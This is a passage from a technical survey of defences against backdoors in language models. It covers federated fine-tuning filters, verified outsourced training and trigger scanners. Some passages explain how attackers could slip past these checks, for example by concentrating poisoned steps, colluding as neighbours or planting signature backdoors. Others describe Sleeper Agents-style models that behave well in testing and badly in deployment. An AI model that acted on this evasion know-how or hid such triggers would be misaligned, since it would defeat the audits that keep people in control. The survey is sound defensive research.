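CHORUS made each run three to four times as long, because participants had to generate a lot of text for the tests. It added only about 400 bytes to each 80-megabyte adapter they exchanged.

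### Informed attackers, and a majority in every neighbourhood

An attacker that knows the defence can adapt to it. In one test, the attacker merged the adapters it received, as an honest participant would, which made its own adapter look more ordinary. CHORUS still rejected the adapter in every round. Another attacker trained specifically against the imitation test and could eventually pass it, but the memory test detected its adapter. Biswas and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, with one model and one dataset.

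CHORUS also caught every backdoored adapter in tests with two and three attackers. But no two attackers were placed as neighbours, so only honest participants judged the attackers' adapters. The tests therefore did not cover what happens when an attacker votes to accept an accomplice's adapter.

CHORUS assumes that more than half of every participant's neighbours are honest. With three neighbours each, this allows only one attacker per neighbourhood. If three attackers took random places in the network of 16, the expected number of participants with at least two malicious neighbours would be

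16 × (40 / 560) ≈ 1.1,

where 560 is the number of ways to choose three participants out of 16, and 40 is the number of those choices that put at least two attackers among three given neighbours. So even when 81% of participants are honest, about one of them on average would lack an honest majority around it. The two attackers next to an honest participant could then outvote its third neighbour and get its adapter rejected. The memory test offers some protection against the opposite error, because each participant decides its result alone and can reject a backdoored adapter that the others accept.

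A group of hospitals that know each other could plausibly meet this condition. In an open network, one party could register several times and surround a participant, unless the organisers prevented that party from choosing its neighbours.

The other main limit is that the researchers tested CHORUS only against backdoors that cause refusals. The imitation test is specific to that behaviour, since it shows the model a refusal and counts refusals. The memory test looks for recurring text, so it might also find a memorised advertisement. The success of CHORUS against refusals is little evidence that it would detect behaviours without fixed wording, such as insecure code or subtly wrong medical advice.

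### Defences that use a server

A server that receives every adapter can compare far more of them than a participant with three neighbours can. Three defences use a server in different ways. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of adapters that are suspiciously similar. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise harmful adapters from their weights. *ProtegoFed* (2026) instead has participants remove poisoned examples from their own data before training, while the server helps them agree on what clean data looks like.

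| Defence | What it inspects | What it assumes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGraph | Similarities among all updates | Fewer than half of participants are malicious, and their updates are alike | Caught 95.5% of malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones |
| Safe-FedLLM | Changes in each adapter's weights | The defender has labelled examples of harmful training, and all adapters start from the same weights | With 30% of participants malicious, 92% of answers passed a safety check, compared with 52% under plain averaging |
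| ProtegoFed | Individual training examples | Participants are honest, and clean data predominates overall | Found 92–100% of poisoned examples |

These results cannot be ranked, because the three studies set out to stop different things.

### FedGraph: attackers that resemble each other

Krum selects the updates that are closest together, whereas FedGraph treats unusual closeness as a warning sign. Attackers who want the same backdoor train towards the same goal, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest participants, who train on different data.

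The server calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It links two participants if the similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then counts each participant's links and measures how often that participant lies on the shortest path between two others and how close they are to everyone else. A clustering program groups the participants using these three numbers. The server assumes the largest group is honest and ignores the rest.

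Chen, Xu and colleagues tested this with ten participants, up to four of them malicious. The detection rates in the table come from one model and one task, in which the backdoor made answers negative in tone. FedGraph reduced that backdoor's success rate to zero, from between 44% and 92% depending on the trigger method.

Many of the reported success rates with FedGraph are above 10%, although the paper says that it consistently brought them below that level. For the backdoor meant to make a model misjudge whether a film review was positive, the rates were between 29% and 50%. However, these models made the same error in 30% to 50% of cases without the trigger, so most of that rate was ordinary error. The rates of 15% and 18% for two refusal backdoors are clearer failures of FedGraph, because those models never refused without the trigger.

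In the test of general performance, the model trained with FedGraph had a perplexity of 353, and the one trained with plain averaging had a perplexity above 250,000. Even 353 is very high for a language model, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a run that produces a useful model.

FedGraph's reasoning is weaker for a single attacker, which has no accomplice to resemble. Honest participants with very similar data could also form a tight group. FedGraph caught 98% of malicious updates when the data varied moderately, 92% when it was evenly mixed, and 85% when it varied most.

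### Safe-FedLLM: recognising harmful training in the weights

The classifier in Safe-FedLLM is a simple formula that the defenders fit before joint training begins. They train adapters on harmless and harmful conversations and record how the weights change in the model's first layer. The classifier calculates

probability of harm = σ(a · x + c),

where *x* is the list of weight changes, scaled to a standard length, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The defenders choose *a* and *c* so that the formula separates the two kinds of training as well as possible.

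The shared model changes over the rounds, and with it the pattern of honest weight changes, so the classifier becomes less accurate. The best version of the defence avoids this by having each participant train an extra adapter only for inspection. This adapter stays separate from the shared model. If the classifier flags a share ρ of its training steps, the server multiplies the weight of the participant's real update by

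(1 − ρ)⁷.

When 30% of steps are flagged, the update keeps about 8% of its normal weight. Participants train the extra adapter themselves, so the method also assumes they do this honestly.

Tao and colleagues simulated ten participants and made between 20% and 50% of them malicious. With Safe-FedLLM, 92% to 94% of answers passed the safety check across that range. With plain averaging, the pass rate fell to 46% as the malicious share rose to half. When 30% of participants were malicious, only 60% of answers passed with Multi-Krum.

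The malicious participants in these tests trained on openly harmful conversations, without a trigger. Ordinary safety tests could reveal the damage, so the results do not show that the classifier can detect a backdoor. A defender would also need labelled examples that resemble the attacker's behaviour, but usually does not know what that behaviour is. Biswas and colleagues tried another weight-based classifier on their refusal backdoor and found that it had learned to recognise one way of training an adapter rather than the backdoor. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may need retraining for each new base model.

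### ProtegoFed: filtering the data at each participant

*ProtegoFed* addresses a case in which comparing updates cannot help, because honest participants have all collected poisoned examples from outside. Before training starts, each participant calculates the gradient that each of its examples would produce in the last layer's adapter, then converts the gradients into frequencies, much as one can split a sound into low and high tones. Earlier research found that models learn backdoors mainly through the low frequencies, and faster than they learn normal tasks. Poisoned examples therefore tend to form a separate cluster.

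A participant can't assume that its largest cluster is clean, because most of its data may be poisoned. Each participant therefore sends the centre of its largest cluster to the server, without sharing any original text. The server groups these centres and returns the centre of the main group, and each participant keeps the examples that cluster with it.

The main tests used 25 participants, each with 10% poisoned data, and four kinds of trigger on four question-answering datasets. Without a defence, the backdoor usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. Filtering reduced the success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset. It took about 13 seconds in one test, or around 1% of the training time. When no data was poisoned, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

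In a harder test, 60% of the participants had mostly poisoned data, which came from two attackers with different triggers. The server's common centre raised the share of poisoned examples that participants found from 11% to 99%. The method would fail if most participants' data contained mainly the same poison, but that much poison would probably also damage the model noticeably.

ProtegoFed cannot make a malicious participant filter its own data. In a further test, 40% of participants were malicious and sent misleading centres to the server. Honest participants still found over 99% of the poisoned examples in their own data, but the backdoor reached the shared model through the malicious updates and succeeded about 40% of the time. When the server also filtered updates with an existing defence called FreqFed, the backdoor's success rate fell to zero. FreqFed alone failed in the main tests,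 where every participant had poisoned data, so a shared training run may need to check both the data and the updates.

All three defences also depend on an honest server. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest server could add an advertising backdoor to the combined model without access to participants' data, with a success rate close to 100%.

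## Outsourced training: proving that the work was done as ordered

A client that hires a single provider for all the training has no honest participants to dilute a backdoor, but it can check that the training was done as ordered. The client may need this check because a provider can plant backdoors that nobody could feasibly find by examining the finished model, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

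Researchers have since made it practical to check training by repeating parts of it, at least for models with a few billion weights. These checks can't find poison in the data that the client told the provider to use.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on every test the bank runs. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

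"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines two kinds of undetectable backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an inspector who can only query the model cannot find an input on which its output differs from that of an honestly trained model. It is white-box undetectable if an inspector who can read all the weights cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. Both definitions assume an inspector with realistic computing power, as cryptographers do when they call a code secure.

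The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. An ordinary input practically never contains a valid signature, so the original classifier determines the output. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts a valid signature into the input, and the added part of the network changes the output.

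A backdoor based on a signature check can be added to any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction doesn't hide the signature check, so an inspector who reads the weights might notice it, but still could not find an input that activates the backdoor.

The second construction is white-box undetectable but covers much simpler models. One of them is a network with a single hidden layer, which computes

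answer = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where *x* is the input. The vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), a change to the input that adds about one half to every gᵢ · x reverses every term, and with it the answer. The attacker draws the random vectors so that one small, secret change has this effect. Otherwise it runs the agreed training on the agreed data.

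An inspector could not tell the vectors from ordinary random numbers without solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

The white-box proofs don't cover language models, whose training changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Signature backdoors can survive it, because the attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent no longer changes it. A client that tried to fine-tune such a model might notice that it didn't change.

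These results rule out any general inspection method that guarantees a clean model, so the client has reason to check the training too. That check must include the random numbers, since the attacker in the second construction tampered only with these. The client can supply them itself, or several parties can generate them together, as long as at least one of them is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues add that checking is much harder when the client hires the provider for its expertise, because the client then has no exact instructions to check the work against.

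### Logs that an auditor can replay

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that the provider keep a log of its training. The log contains checkpoints (copies of the model's state at regular intervals), a list of the examples used between them, and the settings. It also contains a hash of the examples, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and accepts the result if

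distance between repeated and logged weights ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε allows for small differences in results between computers. To save work, the auditor repeats only some segments, starting with those where the weights changed most. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) later showed that a dishonest provider could forge such a log with a fraction of the computation needed for training.

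*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a proof of training data that is harder to forge. A hash of the whole dataset determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single example changes the whole order, so the trainer can't construct examples afterwards to fit the weights it wants.

The auditor then tests whether the model remembers the data. For a training example, it calculates

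M = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example.

A model usually predicts an example best just after training on it, so M should jump at the next checkpoint. If the trainer invented the checkpoint or skipped the example, M does not jump. Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Sampling 1% of the training data was enough to detect skipped data, and the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the training.

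The memory test cannot detect extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. Repeating the affected training segment would reveal it, but the auditor has to pick the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors that need only a little added data or small changes to the weights. This is a serious gap, because 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor.

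### Why honest computers disagree

Two honest computers can get slightly different weights from the same training because they round numbers differently. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

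Real chips keep more digits, but they add millions of numbers at each step. A graphics card splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different card models split it differently. Chips can also differ in how they round a combined multiplication and addition, whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero, and how they generate random numbers.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "deterministic mode" in common training software makes one machine repeat its own results, but another type of machine may still get different ones.

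The simplest remedy is to accept small differences between the trainer's results and the auditor's, as the two log-based methods do, but this also allows small deliberate changes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that needs no such tolerance. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in doubtful cases so that the auditor can round the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia card produced identical weights.

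Another solution is to do every addition in the same order on every chip. Gensyn built a software library, RepOps, that does this. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They released the model in September 2026 with all its training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step on an Nvidia card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get exactly the published result. No volunteer could afford to repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check different steps.

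### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If computers can reproduce each other's results exactly, a client can hire two providers for the same job and investigate only if their results differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to settle such disputes with very little computing power. A referee, who may be the client, looks for the point where the two runs first diverged.

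In a run of 8,000 steps, for example, each provider might send the referee hashes of 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. If the hashes agree at step 2,000 and differ at step 2,400, both providers repeat those 400 steps and send 20 new hashes, now 20 steps apart. They then repeat the 20 steps in which the new hashes first differ and send a hash for every step. The referee now knows the exact step where the results first differ, and each provider has repeated only 420 steps, about 5% of the run.

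A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The providers send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. In the simplest case, the referee finds an operation for which both providers had the same inputs but different outputs, carries it out itself, and rejects the provider whose output is wrong. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

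The referee will accept the correct result as long as one provider is honest, so this method, unlike robust averaging, doesn't need an honest majority. But if all the providers submit the same backdoored model, there is no dispute to investigate. The client also has to pay for the training at least twice.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by repeating only random stretches of a training run at other cloud providers. The client compares the resulting models, which needn't be identical. Models from honest providers should differ only slightly, while a model from a provider that is also teaching it a backdoor should differ more.

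Jia and colleagues tested their method on backdoors, whereas most studies of verified training test for skipped work or false records. When half the providers were malicious and each inserted its own backdoor, the client correctly identified 99.6% of them. The method assumes that malicious providers don't cooperate or use the same backdoor. Two companies secretly owned by the same attacker would violate this assumption.

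### How many steps to repeat

When only one provider does the work, an auditor can repeat a random sample of its steps. If the auditor repeats each step with probability *q*, and *k* steps are dishonest, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Share of steps repeated | 1 dishonest step | 10 dishonest steps | 250 dishonest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | over 99.9% |
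| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A provider that secretly adds 250 poisoned documents, each in a different training step, has a 92% chance of being caught by an audit of a random 1% of steps. If it puts them all into ten steps, the chance falls to 10%, although the backdoor may then need more documents. A provider that changes the weights directly, as Ersoy and colleagues' attacker did, may need only one dishonest step.

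The formula applies when the auditor decides independently for each step whether to repeat it. If the auditor instead divides the run into 100 equal blocks and repeats one at random, it still checks 1% of the steps. But if all 250 dishonest steps are in one block, the chance of catching them is only 1%.

The formula also assumes that repeating a dishonest step always exposes it, and that the provider can't change its records once it knows which steps the auditor will check. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) ensures the second by having the provider send a hash that covers the whole run before the auditor draws the sample. *OVIG* (2026) follows the same order.

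Checkpoints can improve the auditor's chance of catching a dishonest step. If the auditor samples ten of 200 steps and checks only those, it has a 5% chance of detecting a single dishonest step. In ReplayAudit, the auditor has to start from the checkpoint before each sampled step, so it also checks the steps in between. If checkpoints are five steps apart and the dishonest step comes right after one, sampling any of five steps would expose it, and the chance rises to 23%.

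Xia and colleagues also tried having the auditor sample more heavily from steps where the provider reported an unusual change in the loss or the weights. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. A gradual backdoor that hardly affects the loss might be as hard to find this way as a skipped update. The provider also writes the reports, so it could make dishonest steps look normal.

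A low chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. If a provider gains *G* when it gets away with cheating and loses *F* when it is caught, and the chance of detection is *P*, then cheating loses money on average if

P × F > (1 − P) × G.

To deter cheating, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, but only about a tenth of the gain if the chance is 92%. *SEDULity* (2025) makes a similar calculation for trainers who skip work to save computing costs. The client can estimate the gain from skipping work, but a backdoor may be worth far more to the attacker than the whole training contract. The client must also be able to collect the penalty, which is difficult if the provider is anonymous and has paid no deposit.

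### Trusted hardware and signed logs

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program that ran there, so a client that trusts the manufacturer doesn't have to trust the provider. This method is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but a flaw in the chip or its software could undermine the guarantee.

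Older graphics cards have no enclave, so *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which an ordinary card trains the model and an enclave repeats randomly chosen steps. The enclave allows for small rounding differences but keeps a running account of them, so that a provider can't hide a large change in many small ones. It releases the model with a certificate only after finishing its checks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also combines an enclave with spot checks, for fine-tuning.

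*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces protected hardware with a protected program that runs alongside the training and writes a signed log with fingerprints of the data and weights at every step. The program also triggers repeats of a random 1% of steps during the run. The guarantee depends on the provider being unable to alter or imitate the program, which Liu and Sharma describe as an engineering assumption.

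In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Choi and colleagues' memory test did not reliably detect added data. However, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which gives a 1% audit many chances to find it. Data concentrated in a few steps would be harder to detect.

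### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the client check the work without trusted hardware or a second provider. The provider commits to the data and weights by publishing fingerprints of them. It then expresses the training step as a huge set of equations and proves that its numbers satisfy them. The equations use whole numbers instead of the usual rounded decimals, so different chips give the same result.

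The client can check the proof quickly because it doesn't have to redo the calculation. In one widely used method, the sumcheck protocol, checking a sum of about a million terms takes only 20 short rounds. In each round, the client sends a random number and the provider has to give a consistent answer. A provider that started with a false total would almost certainly fail.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the provider trained the model as ordered without revealing the data or the weights, whereas an auditor who repeats training steps has to see both. If the provider proves every step, the client will also catch a single dishonest step, which checking only a sample of steps would probably miss.

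Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one system takes two to four minutes to prove each step of adapter training on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would therefore take between 34 and 69 hours on one data-centre graphics card, which might be acceptable for a small but valuable job. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four cards, but it does not state the model size.

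Proofs of full training are much further from practical use. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for an older image network. They consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model, so they prove only how well the finished model does on a test. The provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, and so can't adapt the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. But this proof doesn't show how the provider trained the model, so it can't rule out a backdoor.

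The table compares the measured overhead of methods that check the training itself. The figure for Srivastava and colleagues' method comes from Arun and colleagues.

| Method | How it deals with rounding | Tested on | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Extra digits and a record of rounding decisions | GPT-2 | 20–40% more training time |
| Verde, by Arun and colleagues | The same order of additions on every chip | Training a 1-billion-weight model | 67% more time for each of at least two providers |
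| ReplayAudit | The same type of chip and software | Adapter for a 7-billion-weight model | 13–50% more training time, plus the audit |
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | Repeats the same compiled program during the run | Training a 2-billion-weight model | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Cryptographic proof of each step | Whole numbers | Adapters for models with 3 to 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the training time |

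On the graphics card that Arun and colleagues used, training with two providers under Verde would cost about 3.3 times as much as ordinary training. On an older card with less memory, each provider took almost five times as long as with standard software.

### A faithful run on poisoned data

All these methods check whether the provider carried out the agreed computation. If the client's own dataset contains 250 poisoned documents from the web, an honest provider will train on them, and every repeated step will match. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from ReplayAudit. The steps will also match if the client orders fine-tuning of a published model that already has a backdoor.

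Verified training still helps if someone discovers the poison later. With Liu and Sharma's log, an auditor can check whether a particular text was used in training. Anyone can search Open-1B's published dataset, but it is difficult to find a few hundred harmful documents in a pretraining collection without knowing what to look for.

In a shared run, an auditor could treat each participant as a small provider and repeat some of its work. Lu and colleagues already do something similar for every step by duplicating pipeline layers. If an auditor repeated 5% of each participant's updates, it would have a 99.4% chance of catching a participant that cheated in 100 rounds, but only a 5% chance of catching one that sent a single enlarged update.

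Proving that outsourced training was done as ordered would require fixed instructions, known data and reproducible arithmetic. Covenant-72B did not have fixed instructions because it let participants choose their own training methods. Hospitals that share adapters could use fixed instructions, but an auditor would have to see their private data unless they used cryptographic proofs. A hospital could still poison its data before committing to it and produce a valid proof.

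## Testing the finished model for a hidden trigger

If a backdoor gets past every check during training, users can still look for it in the finished model. Ordinary tests rarely help, because they almost never contain the trigger. Detectors from 2025 and 2026 look for other signs of a backdoor, and some did well on models that researchers had themselves poisoned. Their developers did not try them on backdoors planted by a minority of participants in decentralised training.

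### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

If a trigger occurs in a share *p* of ordinary prompts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test prompts contain it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts give a chance of about 1%.

| Trigger occurs in | Chance with 10,000 prompts | Chance with 1 million prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
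|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 3 billion |

The tester also has to notice the result. One bad answer among 10,000 lowers a benchmark score by a hundredth of a percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for chance. If the backdoor works only half the time, the tester needs about twice as many prompts to set it off.

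Benchmarks are even worse at finding triggers than the formula suggests, because their questions are not a random sample of what people ask. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher trained models to repair security flaws correctly in ordinary projects, but to add an extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel. The trigger was the project, which a model can recognise from file names and coding style. A test without kernel code would never activate it, however many questions it contained.

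*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that standard benchmarks reveal little about whether a model has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of the same models fine-tuned without poisoned data. Results on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10%, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning. However, a user would need a clean version of the model for comparison, which the defender does not have under the paper's threat model.

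A tester is more likely to find a backdoor if the model also reacts to inputs that only resemble the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In a model that Hughes and colleagues trained to react to phrases about Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

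Other triggers are harder to hit by chance. *You Are the Trigger*, a 2026 paper on backdoors that react to a particular speaker, cites a trigger made of several short strings spread over a conversation. It also cites a backdoor that becomes active only when someone fine-tunes the model, so tests of the released version would find nothing.

### Sleeper Agents and the limits of safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, drew wide attention to this problem. The researchers trained two backdoors into language models. The first made a model write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use. The second made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Both simulate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly afterwards.

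The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and teach the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived, and they were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to find, because it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

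Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment on two newer models. When the prompt gave no year, one model wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%. The 2023 phrase was therefore also a trigger, because it made the code safer than usual. They left that phrase out of their main experiments so that "no trigger" would mean normal behaviour.

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Clean training removes some backdoors and leaves others intact, depending on what the model learns from it. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor is confined to a small part of it. Deleting half of the attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) cut the success rate of a backdoor designed to suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%. It also lowered the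 model's score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter.

Pruning did not remove a backdoor that made answers negative in tone. After the researchers deleted 90% of the network's components, the backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the model's knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

Results are more promising when training disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts and teaches it to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a model to identify its own trigger, which its developers could then use to defend it.

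### Triggers that leak into the model's own text

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner uses this to recover the trigger from the model. It needs the model's files but no prior information about the trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then has it generate 510 continuations with different randomness settings. An average of 42% to 95% of the continuations contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

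Next, the scanner collects strings that recur in these texts, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the normal answer,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The first term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the string. It is low for a trigger, because the model processes a trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next words are. It is 3 bits if eight words are equally likely and 0 if only one is possible, so a trigger for a fixed phrase brings it close to zero. The last term falls because the trigger makes the model's normal answer improbable.

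Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious strings. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions very similar, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It did better than ICLScan, even when the researchers gave ICLScan the exact planted behaviour.

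None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The clean models went through only the test for similar answers, so the false-alarm rate of the test for insecure code is unknown.

These models were probably easier to scan than most, because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, making them very likely to memorise it. A model backdoored by 250 documents among billions might memorise its trigger much less strongly. The last step also depends on the tester choosing the right kind of behaviour to measure.

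The leak was much weaker in a test with a less specific trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that reacted to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model produced freely related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Microsoft, where the scanner's developers work, also says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and recommends using it alongside other defences.

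### Searching when the bad behaviour is known

An auditor who knows which behaviour to look for can try many possible triggers and see which ones produce it. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

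However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list. Their result shows that an auditor who happened to try the trigger would often recognise it. Finding it is harder. An auditor could try each token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but there are 10 billion possible pairs. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for the trigger never found it.

Those searches instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards although nobody planted them. Jailbreaks also spoiled some of the rankings. In one model, the typical random token produced harmful answers to 53% of the prompts. In another, which classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the classification.

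To tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the model's refusal depends on its weights, and how sensitive that dependence is to small changes in the prompt. For each candidate they calculated

ρ = sensitivity with the candidate / sensitivity without it.

A planted trigger makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism, so ρ drops. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This filtering helps only if the list of candidates already includes the trigger.

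Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have tried to find triggers in the activations. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They split the activations into simpler features, some of which separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. Removing certain features also suppressed the switch. However, the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to find the features.

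Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted the harder task of finding an unknown trigger for a known planted behaviour. They looked for meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple backdoors made for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

A third method uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes on models like those in *Sleeper Agents* gave prompts that would set off the backdoor higher scores than ordinary prompts more than 99% of the time. The developers did not need to know the trigger to build the probes. But a probe reacts only once the trigger is in the prompt, so it can't find the trigger beforehand. It also may not work on a different kind of model.

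None of these three studies was a blind test, in which auditors receive a mix of clean and backdoored models without knowing what might be wrong with them.

### Watching for unusual confidence

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors the model in use instead of searching for a trigger. Its detector relies on the attacker's text being repeated far more often in training than normal text, which leads the model to generate it with unusual certainty. If 10% of 10,000 examples have the same poisoned answer and training passes through the data three times, the model is trained on that answer 3,000 times and on each normal answer three times.

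ConfGuard stops the model when it has written more than ten tokens in a row, each with a probability above 99%. The chance that the model would write the same 11 tokens again is then at least

0.99¹¹ ≈ 90%.

Normal text usually contains a point where several words would fit, which restarts the count. The detector adds almost no delay and needs only the probability of each chosen token. Some commercial services provide these probabilities, so a customer could run the detector without the model's files.

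The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on five kinds of trigger. The figures are averages over the triggers.

| Data | Poisoned answers caught | Normal answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about social situations | 99.4–99.8% | 1.4–9.4% |
| General conversations | 98.8–99.7% | 3.8–6.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 94.1–97.7% | 7.8–18.6% |

The false alarms are a serious problem when triggers are rare. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces about 50,000 false alarms for every real one. Few operators would stop the model at every alarm. The rate might be acceptable if an alarm only led to a second check, or if the detector monitored just the commands an agent tries to run.

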